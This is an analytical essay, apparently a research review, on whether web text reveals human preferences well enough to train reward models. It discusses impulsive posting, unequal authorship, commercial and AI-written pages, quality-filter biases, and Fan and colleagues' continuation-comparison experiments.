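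The survey's proof assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations by experts. That is reasonable for checked solutions to math problems. For replies to the job question, it would mean assuming that the people who posted slogans were experts in career advice, and that the slogan was the best reply because it was the most common.

A weaker assumption is that people choose well on average but make random errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a standard formula for this:

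P(r|p) = e^(βu(r)) / Σ e^(βu(r′))

Here u(r) is how much the writer values ending r, the sum covers all the endings the writer could have chosen, and β measures how consistently the writer picks the endings they value more. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the writer almost always picks the best option. Taking logarithms gives log P(r|p) = βu(r) plus a constant. If writers choose this way, ranking endings by likelihood gives the same order as the writer's own ranking.

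The continuation score does not, even then. Substituting this expression into the ideal score gives

s(p, r) = βu(r) − log q(r) + constant

The score equals the writer's scaled preference minus a term for how common the ending is in the pool. That term depends on what other people wrote on other occasions, not on what this writer wanted.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the formula itself because people's errors are partly systematic. Anger, for example, makes all of a person's replies harsher, so collecting more angry replies doesn't average the error away.

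### The options a writer had

Suppose a social network user reads a stranger's post proposing to close the town library. She types "You clearly never needed one, you illiterate clown" and posts it at once. A week later the stranger repeats his proposal and she types the same reply, but this time the site asks her to reread it first, and she decides not to post it.

She posted the insult in one discussion and said nothing in the other, though she could have done either both times, so P* ranks neither option above the other. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the message asking her to reread is an ancillary condition. Only the insult left any text, so a web archive that copied both discussions would contain it but no sign that she had ever decided against posting it.

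Twitter tested such a message in a randomized experiment with 219,052 users, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) describe in *Reconsidering Tweets*. When the site asked people to review a reply that looked offensive, they sent it unchanged 69% of the time, revised it 22% of the time and dropped it 9% of the time. For every 100 of these drafts, an archive could therefore contain 91 replies, but not the nine that people dropped or the original wording of the 22 that they revised.

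In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, a study of 3.9 million users, 71% typed something and then decided not to post it at least once in 17 days. These decisions are arguably better evidence of preference than most published text, because the person had the finished words on the screen and rejected them. But web archives can't collect them, because the text was never posted.

Jeon and colleagues explain that to learn from an implicit choice, we have to specify the options the person chose from. They warn that if nobody observed the options, we may guess them wrongly and infer the wrong reward. If the user considered only the insult and silence, her first reply shows that she preferred the insult to silence, but not that she preferred it to a polite objection.

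We could avoid guessing by saying her options included everything she could have typed. Then P* can't rank any other text above the insult, because she picked the insult when every other text was available. Nor can it rank the insult above anything she writes on other occasions, since the insult was available then too. We would learn only that she prefers anything she sometimes writes over anything she never writes.

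In a continuation comparison, the ending labeled as rejected might be a paragraph about tire pressure that somebody else wrote for a different page. The writer didn't turn it down, because nobody offered it to her. The comparison uses neither her real options nor everything she could have typed. Fan and colleagues prefer wrong endings that resemble the true one, so that the model can't tell them apart by topic or style alone. This makes the comparison harder for the model, but the writer still didn't reject the wrong ending. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain "no explicit human notion" of a better response.

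Some text comes with a record of the alternatives. When a wiki editor replaces a sentence, the site may keep both versions, so we know that the editor saw the old one and preferred the new one. A continuation comparison made from the current page does not use the old version.

### The conditions of writing

The missing conditions matter because they determine whether the insult is suspect, and its wording would be the same either way. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude the user's choice from the welfare-relevant domain if she had misread the post and the stranger actually wanted to keep the library open, but they would keep it if she had read the post correctly and lost her temper.

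Web pages do record a few conditions. One page that Fan and colleagues print from their training data is a physics discussion in which every comment has a name, a date and a time. We might learn from a similar page that the user posted her insult at 1:40 in the morning, but not whether she had been drinking, or whether she works nights and is usually awake then.

The audience the user imagined also matters. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* supports the theory that people hold back posts because of the audience they imagine. People in the study held back posts more often than comments, and most often status updates and posts to groups. An archive can't show whom the user had in mind when she wrote the insult, even if it shows who could read it.

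When we pool text written under different conditions, the result depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the user types ten insults a year, drops each one that the site prompts her to reread, and posts the rest. She leaves nine insults a year if the site prompts her one time in ten, and none if it prompts her every time. Because of this difference in the site's design, a model trained on the first archive would learn that insults often follow posts about libraries and a model trained on the second would not, even though she would behave the same way under the same conditions.

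We can't be sure that the second archive is closer to her considered values. She may have dropped the insults because she thought the message was a warning and feared losing her account. The Twitter users who sent their replies unchanged may have thought again and stood by every word, or they may have dismissed the message without reading it. We would need to know what the message made them think about, and we can't learn that from the text or the time of posting.

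### Writing about a thing and choosing it

A shopper who picks pears gets the pears, but when the user posts that the stranger should "go and live in a cave", all she has chosen is to publish the sentence. She probably doesn't want him to move into a cave. Similarly, a novelist who describes a poisoning prefers that scene to other scenes, and we learn nothing about the novelist's attitude to poisoning.

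Jeon and colleagues use the word "grounding" for the rule that connects an option to the outcomes a system can evaluate. In their example, a person tells a robot, "Do not go over the water", and the robot can interpret this as a choice of all the routes that stay on land. This works because the person is instructing the robot and both know what the instruction is about.

Most web text isn't an instruction to anyone, and it can be interpreted in several ways. We could interpret the insult as a choice to publish it, a wish for what it describes, or an example of how to answer people who want to close libraries. A reward model that scores a chatbot's replies uses the last interpretation, because a high score for the insult makes the chatbot more likely to say something similar. The user didn't choose to make a chatbot say such things, and she might enjoy insulting a stranger but still be furious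 if a chatbot insulted her.

Bernheim and Rangel's test for separating options from ancillary conditions shows the problem. A red car is red whoever picks it, but the truth or effect of many sentences depends on who says them. "I moved for work and never regretted it" may be true and helpful when a person who moved writes it under the question about the job, but it is false when a chatbot says it. "I forgive you" grants forgiveness only when the injured person says it. So a person's decision to write such a sentence is a poor guide to whether a chatbot should produce it.

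The difficulty is smaller for text whose value doesn't depend on who wrote it. A correct proof is still correct when a chatbot repeats it, and a good pancake recipe is still good. This may be one reason mathematical web text suits the method relatively well.

### Pooling the writers

A model learns from many writers at once. If writer i follows prompt p with ending r with probability P_i(r|p), and n_i passages by that writer with this prompt survive in the data, then the pooled probability is

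P(r|p) = Σ w_i P_i(r|p), where w_i = n_i / Σ n_j

Each writer's weight, w_i, is their share of the surviving text. Suppose 100 people reply to posts about the library. Ten are heavy users who each leave 50 replies, and 60% of those replies are insults. The other 90 leave one reply each, and 10% of those are insults.

The heavy users leave 500 replies, including 300 insults, and the others leave 90 replies, including 9 insults. Insults make up 309 of the 590 replies, or 52%. The figure would be 15% if every person had the same weight. The ten heavy users have 85% of the influence on what the model learns, and somebody who reads the discussion every day without replying has none. Being insulted gives the man who wants to close the library no influence either, unless he writes about the experience.

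The weights depend on what survives as well as on what people write. If the user regrets her insult and deletes it before anyone copies the page, she reduces her weight and the share of insults in the data. Reflection can influence an archive in this way. But if other people quote the insult to condemn it, the archive may contain it many times.

The continuation score corrects for some of this, though it doesn't give people equal weight. If the heavy users post insults under everything, insults will also be common in the pool. If insults make up half the pool, the ratio is 0.52/0.5, and the score is close to zero. Polite thanks that people post under everything would lose their advantage in the same way. But an insult that applies only to people who want to close libraries keeps a high score.

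Giving everyone the same weight would still not produce an average of people's welfare. Suppose 60 of 100 writers slightly prefer a blunt style, which is worth 1 to each of them, and 40 strongly prefer a gentle style, which is worth 5 to each of them. If they all write as they prefer, blunt replies outnumber gentle ones 60 to 40, but the gentle style has the larger total benefit, 200 compared with 60.

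People who care more should choose more consistently, but the formula for noisy choice can't separate how much a writer cares from how consistent they are, because it contains only the product of β and u. A writer who cares five times as much about a reply produces exactly the same frequencies as one who is five times as consistent. To compare how much two writers care, we would have to know how consistent each of them is, which we can't learn from the text. None of these calculations includes the effect on readers, who may gain or lose far more from a reply than its writer does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn more generally that the sum of people's expressed preferences may not track their welfare, even when researchers have asked for those preferences directly.

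### Advice, regret and argument

The best reply to all this is that text contains much more than a list of choices. A log of clicks records what a person selected and when. On the web, people also explain why they chose something, say whether it was the right choice, argue with others about it, and advise strangers to do the opposite. A person who took the job in another city might write that the salary was good, that she was lonely for two years, and that she would go again but would find a flat near her colleagues.

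Text can supply some of the information that the insult lacked. Suppose the user writes the next day: "I was horrible to someone about the library last night. I'd slept three hours and I thought he was the councillor who shut the pool. He wasn't." She tells us what she chose, under what conditions, what she had misunderstood, and what she now thinks of it. Her confusion about the man's identity is a good reason to treat the insult as suspect. If she had written only that she was sorry, we would know that her view had changed, but not that the earlier one was based on a mistake.

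Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. A film of the street would show people walking in front of cars, but a visitor's blog post about nearly being hit would make clear that the visitor did not want to take the risk. An analyst could use thousands of such posts to find out which kinds of choices people tend to make by mistake.

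Text also shows how people evaluate things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that AI systems should learn what evaluative concepts mean. Words such as "cruel", "tactful" and "reckless" both describe and judge an action. A model trained on many arguments about whether a reply was cruel or merely frank could learn which facts people consider relevant, such as whether the target was a child or had asked for an honest opinion, even if those people disagree about the particular case. It would learn very little about this from a record of who clicked on the reply.

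A model could learn from web text what tends to follow from a choice, which choices people later disown and under what conditions, what reasons they give, and how they use words of praise and blame. This information is much closer to people's considered values than a count of what they post. But using it to judge what is good for someone requires further assumptions.

One assumption behind treating a sentence on the web as a choice is that people mean what they write. But a company that sells career coaching has a reason to publish stories about people who regretted staying in their old jobs, and those stories may look just like honest ones.

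Another assumption is that people who write about their choices resemble those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people take a job in another city, and 100 of them regret it. If 30% of those who regret it write about it, and 2% of those who are happy do, there will be 30 stories of regret and 18 of satisfaction. A model trained to treat these stories as typical would estimate that 63% of people regret moving, when the true figure is 10%. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how much more likely unhappy people are to write.

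The model also relies on one person's verdict applying to another. Bernheim and Rangel allow this to a limited extent when nearly all of a person's own choices are suspect, for example because of dementia. An analyst may then rely on the choices of people who are otherwise similar but can decide for themselves. The stranger who asks about the job can decide for himself, so this exception doesn't cover him, and a writer who was lonely in a new city may have little in common with him. Advice that includes reasons is more useful to him because he can check whether they apply.

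Finally, as with the Doritos, somebody has to decide how much weight to give a later judgment over the original choice. Writing a regretful post is also a choice, shaped by its own circumstances. The user may have apologized because she had thought about what she did, or because her employer had seen the insult.

Even if we accept all these assumptions, continuation training doesn't apply the verdicts to the choices they are about. When the procedure cuts the discussion of the library just before the insult, the insult is the true ending and counts as preferred. When it cuts the next day's post after "I was horrible to someone about the library last night", the apology counts as preferred too. A model that scores both correctly has learned that insults follow such discussions and that regret follows such insults. The loss doesn't require the model to lower the insult's score because of the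 regret, although a model might make some such connection on its own.

A developer could make the connection deliberately, for example by asking a language model whether the writer of a reply would still stand by it the next day and basing the score on the answer. The answer might be accurate, because the model was trained on many apologies. But by choosing that question, the developer would be assuming that what people think the next day should count for more than what they thought when they wrote the reply.

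## What studies of online behavior and web archives show about who writes and why

Nobody has measured how much web text its writers would disown the next day. The closest evidence comes from social networks, where researchers can compare what people do with what they say they want. Most of these studies record reading and clicking, which add no text to the web, so they are only indirect evidence about impulsive writing.

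### Impulse in reading and clicking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two ways of choosing posts for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One was Twitter's ranking, which predicted whether a user would reply to a post, share it or linger on it. The other listed the newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users saw the top ten posts from each, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see posts like these on Twitter.

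Overall, users rated the posts from Twitter's ranking slightly higher than those in the newest-first list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). But they rated the political posts it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first list, and judged their authors much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. The gap in ratings for political posts is small, but we would expect it if anger holds people's attention against their better judgment.

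Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's twenty or so posts by what the user said they wanted to see. The new top ten were less angry than Twitter's selection but about as hostile towards the other political side. Most of the hostility that disappeared was towards the user's own side. This may be partly because the small pool held few civil posts from opponents. It may also be that many people want to read attacks on their opponents and would say so after thinking about it.

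In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether haste distorts what an algorithm learns about people. Participants in a laboratory experiment chose among films that strangers had recommended. The experimenters assigned the strangers' names at random, so that some strangers seemed to belong to the participant's group and others didn't. Participants favored films recommended by their own group, especially when rushed. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

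Agan and colleagues describe the effect with a formula for the probability that a user clicks on a post:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if someone from another group wrote it and 0 otherwise, and b is the automatic bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. When u = 2, the user has an 88% chance of clicking on a post from their own group. For a post from another group, the chance is 86% if b = 0.1 and 73% if b = 0.5.

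An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted clicks puts the own-group post first in both cases, even though people in the slow case click on the two posts almost equally often. Ranking can therefore turn a slight tendency in behavior into a fixed order. A reward model could do the same with a slight tendency in what people write, because developers train chatbots towards the higher-scoring answer, however small the gap.

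The researchers then looked for this pattern on Facebook. Its News Feed ranks friends' posts using data on scrolling, which users described as fairly automatic. Another feature suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated preferences could explain, and in India it did the same to posts by friends of another religion. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias in either country. The two features differ in other ways, so the laboratory result is better evidence that haste causes the bias.

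Two more sources cover how people use online platforms rather than what they write. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that people's regret about a social media session depended less on its length than on how far it overran what they had intended. Some knew they were overrunning and carried on. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, points out that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The researchers accept that behavior may sometimes match what people want on reflection, and they don't think surveys can simply replace behavioral data, because people often can't explain their own preferences.

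### Impulse in writing

Typing a paragraph takes more effort than pausing to read one, so writing may be less automatic than the behavior in these studies. But the best direct evidence, a Twitter experiment in which users revised or dropped 31% of their offensive replies when prompted to reconsider, suggests that many of those replies were impulsive.

The comparison with a control group suggests a smaller effect. Over six weeks, users who could receive the message sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, and users who couldn't sent 6.20, so the chance to pause prevented about one offensive reply in sixteen. This probably understates the effect of a pause, since Twitter showed each person the message at most twice a day. But the more often people saw the message, the more likely they were to send their replies unchanged.

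Katsaros and colleagues had also expected users who received the message to delete fewer posts afterwards, because they would have fewer hasty ones to regret. Both groups deleted about 18 posts each. Perhaps people seldom delete what they regret, or don't regret most of their offensive replies. Either way, we can't assume that writers' later deletions remove impulsive text from an archive.

We know more about what regretted posts look like than about how common they are. In a 2011 study that Katsaros and colleagues describe, Wang and co-authors used interviews, diaries and surveys to ask Facebook users about posts they regretted. Users commonly regretted negative or offensive comments, and often said they had been venting frustration or were highly emotional when they posted. The traveler who abused the railway staff after his train was cancelled fits this pattern. But because the study asked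 about regretted posts, it can't show what share of all posts people regret.

Offensive replies also made up only around 3% of what users in the control group sent during the experiment, which was about 199 replies each, even though Twitter had enrolled only people who wrote at least one offensive reply. People can also write positive things on impulse, such as a rave review of a tent they haven't unpacked, but no experiment has tested the effect of asking people to reconsider rave reviews.

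### A few people write most of the comments

Even if every writer reflected for a week before posting, web text would still represent some people far more than others. Researchers often measure this imbalance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and close to 1 if one person writes nearly everything. The coefficient is about 0.75 for the invented library discussion, where ten people left 500 replies between them and ninety people left one each.

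Real figures can come close to that. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers write for posts on X (formerly Twitter). *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that inequality in news comments came mainly from a small group who comment extremely often, and much less from people who comment slightly less than average.

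*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that Reddit comments are distributed more unequally among users in larger communities. Some accounts posted around ten million comments a month, or nearly four every second, so they were certainly bots. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found high and very stable concentration over time, but it measured interactions, which include both writing posts and the attention those posts receive.

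A model that gives every passage the same weight will therefore learn mostly from heavy writers in places like these. We can't tell from the figures whether that is good or bad, because a heavy writer raises the Gini coefficient just as much by insulting strangers as by answering their questions.

### Pages written to sell

Comments are only a small part of the text that language models learn from. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens from the archive into 24 formats, based on the style and purpose of each page. They had a large language model label example pages, then trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the whole sample.

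Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the text. Most of the heated replies in the studies of impulse would fall into this category, so even if half of all comments were impulsive, they would be only about 4% of the sample. Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9%, and could include both rants and posts written carefully over a year.

Product pages came second, at 11.5%. Another 2.2% was spam and advertising, including pages stuffed with keywords for search engines. Adding organizations' announcements (3.4%) and self-descriptions (1.7%) brings the total to about 19%. This is a rough estimate of how much text directly serves organizations that want customers or attention. It may be too high, since the product category includes university course descriptions and some of the announcements come from government agencies. But it also leaves out personal blogs that may earn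 commissions on products they recommend, and news articles whose headlines may be written to rank in search results.

Nobody seems to have measured the share of pages written mainly to rank well in searches. The nearest figure is the 2.2% for spam, but Wettig and colleagues measured it after removing duplicates and obvious junk, which had reduced 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Pages written for search engines can be competent and readable, which makes them hard to separate from pages written for people.

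Organizations look more important when we count websites instead of words. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language sites that had a page describing their creators. About three-quarters belonged to organizations and one-quarter to individuals. Organizations may be more likely to write such a page, but the count is still some evidence that the web isn't mostly people talking to one another.

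### Text written by AI

AI writes or edits text on a growing share of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages and corrected for its mistakes, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before chatbots were common. The share has recently grown by about 8 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points in 2023 and 2024.

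In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages only in English a month later. Both teams used the same detector, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for those it missed. Differences in which pages they counted may also explain some of the gap. The true level is therefore uncertain, though both teams found a steep rise.

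New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of it on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which they estimate make up 10% to 15% of the total. Visokay and colleagues cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles had leveled off by early 2026. The AI share of the whole web can still keep rising, because newer pages gradually outnumber those from before 2022.

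AI text is most common on sites we would expect to be selling something. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of pages at .com addresses, compared with about 6% at .edu and .gov addresses. Sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) reports that AI had written most of the text on about 10% of the sites Bing returned for the titles of 2,000 how-to articles, compared with 4.3% in a random sample of the web. Many of these sites looked like generic blogs with a lot of advertisements and made-up authors.

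A web page written by a chatbot reflects the publisher's choice to put it online, perhaps without reading it closely. Developers probably trained the chatbot on human comparisons, so a new reward model that learns from recent web text may pick up some of the tastes of the annotators who shaped earlier systems, even if its own developer hired none.

### What quality filters keep

Developers usually run filters that score each page they collect and discard the low-scoring ones, so a page must pass a second selection after its author decides to publish it. Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu, which was trained on a language model's ratings, scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext gives high scores to pages that resemble a set of reference texts, most of them conversations with GPT-4. Each filter kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion of 200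 billion tokens.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Spam and advertising | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

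FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext both filter out most sales text, which weakens the case that a reward model mainly learns what sellers want. But FineWeb-Edu removes an even larger share of user reviews. It raises the ratio of words in product pages to words in user reviews from about six to one to about twenty to one, so a larger share of the remaining text about products comes from sellers. DCLM-fasttext lowers the ratio to a little over two to one.

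The filters also change the share of text from comment sections and forums in opposite directions. FineWeb-Edu roughly halves it, and DCLM-fasttext raises it by half, so switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-fasttext nearly triples it. We expect this text to contain most of the impulsive writing, but also many of the arguments and second thoughts.

Developers choose filters largely by how well models trained on the filtered text do on standard tests, and Wettig and colleagues show that the best mixture of text depends on the test. The best mixture for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, includes more academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while the best one for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, includes more tutorials. "Quality" in this sense means how much a page helps a model do well on a test, which may have little to do with whether its author thought carefully.

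Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters to the sites in their collection and compared the results with what the creators said about themselves, to see whose pages the filters kept. In one simulation, each filter kept only the tenth of pages it scored highest. A filter trained to recognize pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43% of the pages by game developers, more than four times the average. In another simulation, each filter removed only the tenth it scored lowest, and the same filter removed 31% of the pages by home inspectors.

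A filter trained on Wikipedia favored pages by opera singers and composers. Its removal rate for pages by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma" was about twice the average. The filter is therefore more likely to remove a mother's guide to caring for a sick child than a soprano's biography, even if the guide took longer to write and gives excellent advice.

Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters removed organizations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even on the same topic. One set of simple rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. They had expected the filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors, but organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

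The filters that score pages with a trained model also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Lucy and colleagues describe a study by Gururangan and co-authors, who tested a copy of the filter used for GPT-3 on high school newspapers and found that it gave higher scores to those from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. *QuRating* (2024) found that choosing pages for their writing style removed more text by YouTubers and hackers, while choosing for educational value removed more by DJs and drummers.

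Filters for harmful content make other mistakes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of slurs flagged the second group slightly more often. One flagged sentence only described a drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters.

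Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. We can't infer from this how often such filters are wrong in general, because there were only two annotators and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The sentences also mention these groups but weren't necessarily written by their members. Still, a filter that discards sentences because they contain a certain word also discards those in which people use that word to describe their own lives.

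Filtering therefore adds the filter designers' choices to those of the writers. The designers picked Wikipedia, Reddit links or GPT-4 conversations as models of good text, usually without meaning to decide whose values a reward model would learn. Continuation comparisons also reflect such choices, since Fan and colleagues started from filtered pages.

### From a writer's motive to a model's scores

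Even if we knew the motive behind every page, we wouldn't know how many pages work against their readers. A moving company that wants bookings may publish an honest checklist for moving day, because people who find it useful are more likely to call. A recipe site that earns its money from advertising needs recipes that work, or visitors will use another site next time. In such cases the seller supplies what readers would want on reflection, and the 11.5% of text on product pages includes a lot of accurate information about sizes, prices and materials.

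This argument works best when readers can judge the result. Anyone can tell whether a pancake is good, but a borrower persuaded by a lender's page may need years to find out that the loan was a mistake. Readers may also return to a site for reasons they wouldn't endorse, as the model of an impulsive and a reflective self implies. The studies of web archives classify pages without data on what readers later thought of them, so they can't separate the useful checklist from the harmful loan advice.

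Good motives don't guarantee accurate text either. The woman who wrote the dementia guide may have misremembered a dose, and if she did, a model that learns from her page learns the wrong dose along with her kindness.

What a model learns also depends on the training method. In a continuation comparison, a sales pitch can score high or low depending on the wrong endings it is compared with, as the advert for movers did. A base model that learns to predict advertisements has to recognize them, which might help developers train it to score them lower later. A tenth of the training text could have far more or far less than a tenth of the influence on the scores, and that influence can't be determined by counting pages. To measure it, researchers have to train reward models on known text and see which answers the models then score more highly.

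## Experiments that train reward models on raw text

Fan and colleagues trained several reward models on continuation comparisons and checked the scores against standard tests of human preference. They used two collections of mathematical pages from Common Crawl, FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath-40B. They joined the pages into one long stream and cut it into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin halfway through a proof. A piece can also contain the end of one page and the start of the next, in which case part of the "preferred" ending may have been written by someone who never saw the opening.

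Fan and colleagues chose mathematical text to test the method, but say that it could in principle use any web text. This choice let them use a benchmark's non-mathematical questions to check whether the training had wider effects. They concede that the logical structure of mathematical writing may help the method slightly.

The experiments started from four language models. Two were base models from Meta's Llama family, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two were instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Developers train instruction-tuned models to answer requests, usually using answers that people wrote or rated, so only the Llama runs test the effect of web text without that human input.

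Fan and colleagues discourage scores far from zero by adding a centering penalty of 0.01 times the squared scores. Suppose the true ending scores 12 and a wrong one 11. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31, the same as for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. But the penalty is 2.65 for the large scores and 0.005 for the small ones, so training pulls the scores towards zero.

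### Scores on preference benchmarks

RewardBench, the main test, consists of prompts with answers that its makers sorted into better and worse. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer highest. The first version has two answers per prompt, so guessing gets 50%, while the second usually has four, so guessing gets about 25%. The second version covers mathematics, factual accuracy, following instructions, and safety, which includes refusing dangerous requests.

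The extra layer that produces the score contains random numbers before training. With five different random layers, the Llama 3B model averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, close to guessing. Training one such model on 11 million tokens of web text improved its score by up to 7.7 points overall, with gains of up to 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining questions.

| Starting model | RewardBench 1 | RewardBench 2 |
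|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (base) | 60.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3B (base) | 65.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3B (instruction-tuned) | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 7B (instruction-tuned) | 73.8% | 57.0% |

After the same kind of training, the two 3B models are 10 points apart on RewardBench 2. That gap is larger than the Llama model's gain from the web text, so the choice of starting model seems to matter at least as much as the text.

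These scores are far below those of the best reward models trained on labeled preferences. The 3B model in Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs, scores 74.7% on RewardBench 2, and one with only 0.6B parameters scores 61.3%. Training on web text closed about a sixth of the gap between the Llama 3B model's starting score and the score of the Skywork model of the same size.

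The gains are also probably somewhat inflated by luck, because Fan and colleagues report the highest benchmark score on each learning curve. They list one random seed for each starting model, and the starting score alone varies by several points from seed to seed. The 16-point gain on mathematics is too large to be explained by this variation, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the 5.4-point gain on safety.

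### What the gains depend on

Fan and colleagues then changed the recipe one part at a time, always with the Llama 3B model. The standard recipe uses FineMath, batches of 32, and cuts that can fall mid-sentence.

| Recipe | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
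| InfiMM-WebMath text | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No centering penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

Without the penalty, the peak score for each group of questions is slightly higher, but the peak overall score is lower. This can happen because the groups peak at different points in training, so the figures in a row may not all come from the same version of the model.

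Larger batches produce more comparisons from the same text. The 11 million tokens yield about 50,000 comparisons in batches of 8 and about 222,000 in batches of 32. The gains on mathematics grow with batch size, while gains on other subjects hardly increase beyond batches of 16.

Reward models trained on FineMath did better than those trained on InfiMM-WebMath, as ordinary language models had in earlier work. This result fits the idea that better pages contain better judgments, but it fits equally well with the idea that better pages are more coherent.

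Where Fan and colleagues cut the text made the largest difference. When they cut only between sentences, nearly all of the overall gain disappeared. They explain that this version discards many passages, so those left in a batch come from unrelated pages and the wrong endings are easy to reject. In the standard version, many passages in a batch come from the same page, which makes the right ending harder to identify.

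Grammar may be a simpler reason as well. If the opening stops at "the height of the", the true ending has to start with something like "room", and many of the other endings don't fit grammatically. The two versions differ in both respects, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The people who wrote the pages had the same preferences wherever the cuts fell, so a change from 0.8 points to 7.7 that comes from moving the cuts is hard to describe as the discovery of more human preferences.

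### Choosing answers and training a policy

A reward model can be useful even if it does poorly on a benchmark, so Fan and colleagues also tested theirs in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks one. They tried up to 32 answers on two sets of mathematics problems, a test of toxic language and a test of following instructions. The reward models that started from Llama 3B and Qwen 7B generally picked better answers as N grew, though the Llama one barely helped the smallest answer-writing model. The Skywork models were better in most settings. The gap narrowed when a more capable model wrote the answers, and the Qwen reward model sometimes beat one of the two Skywork models.

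The centering penalty roughly doubled the benefit of best-of-N selection on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without the penalty, accuracy rose for small N, then declined, and finally fell below that of picking answers at random. Selection always takes the highest-scoring answer, so a few answers with scores that are far too high do more damage as the number of candidates grows.

For the hardest test, Fan and colleagues used the scores to train a policy, the usual name for the language model that reward training changes. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, and the training procedure adjusts each answer's score as follows:

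adjusted score = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Fan and colleagues trained two Llama policies this way on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. As a control, they also trained policies on scores from the Qwen 7B model before any web-text training, when its scoring layer was still random.

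| Source of the scores | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B after web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

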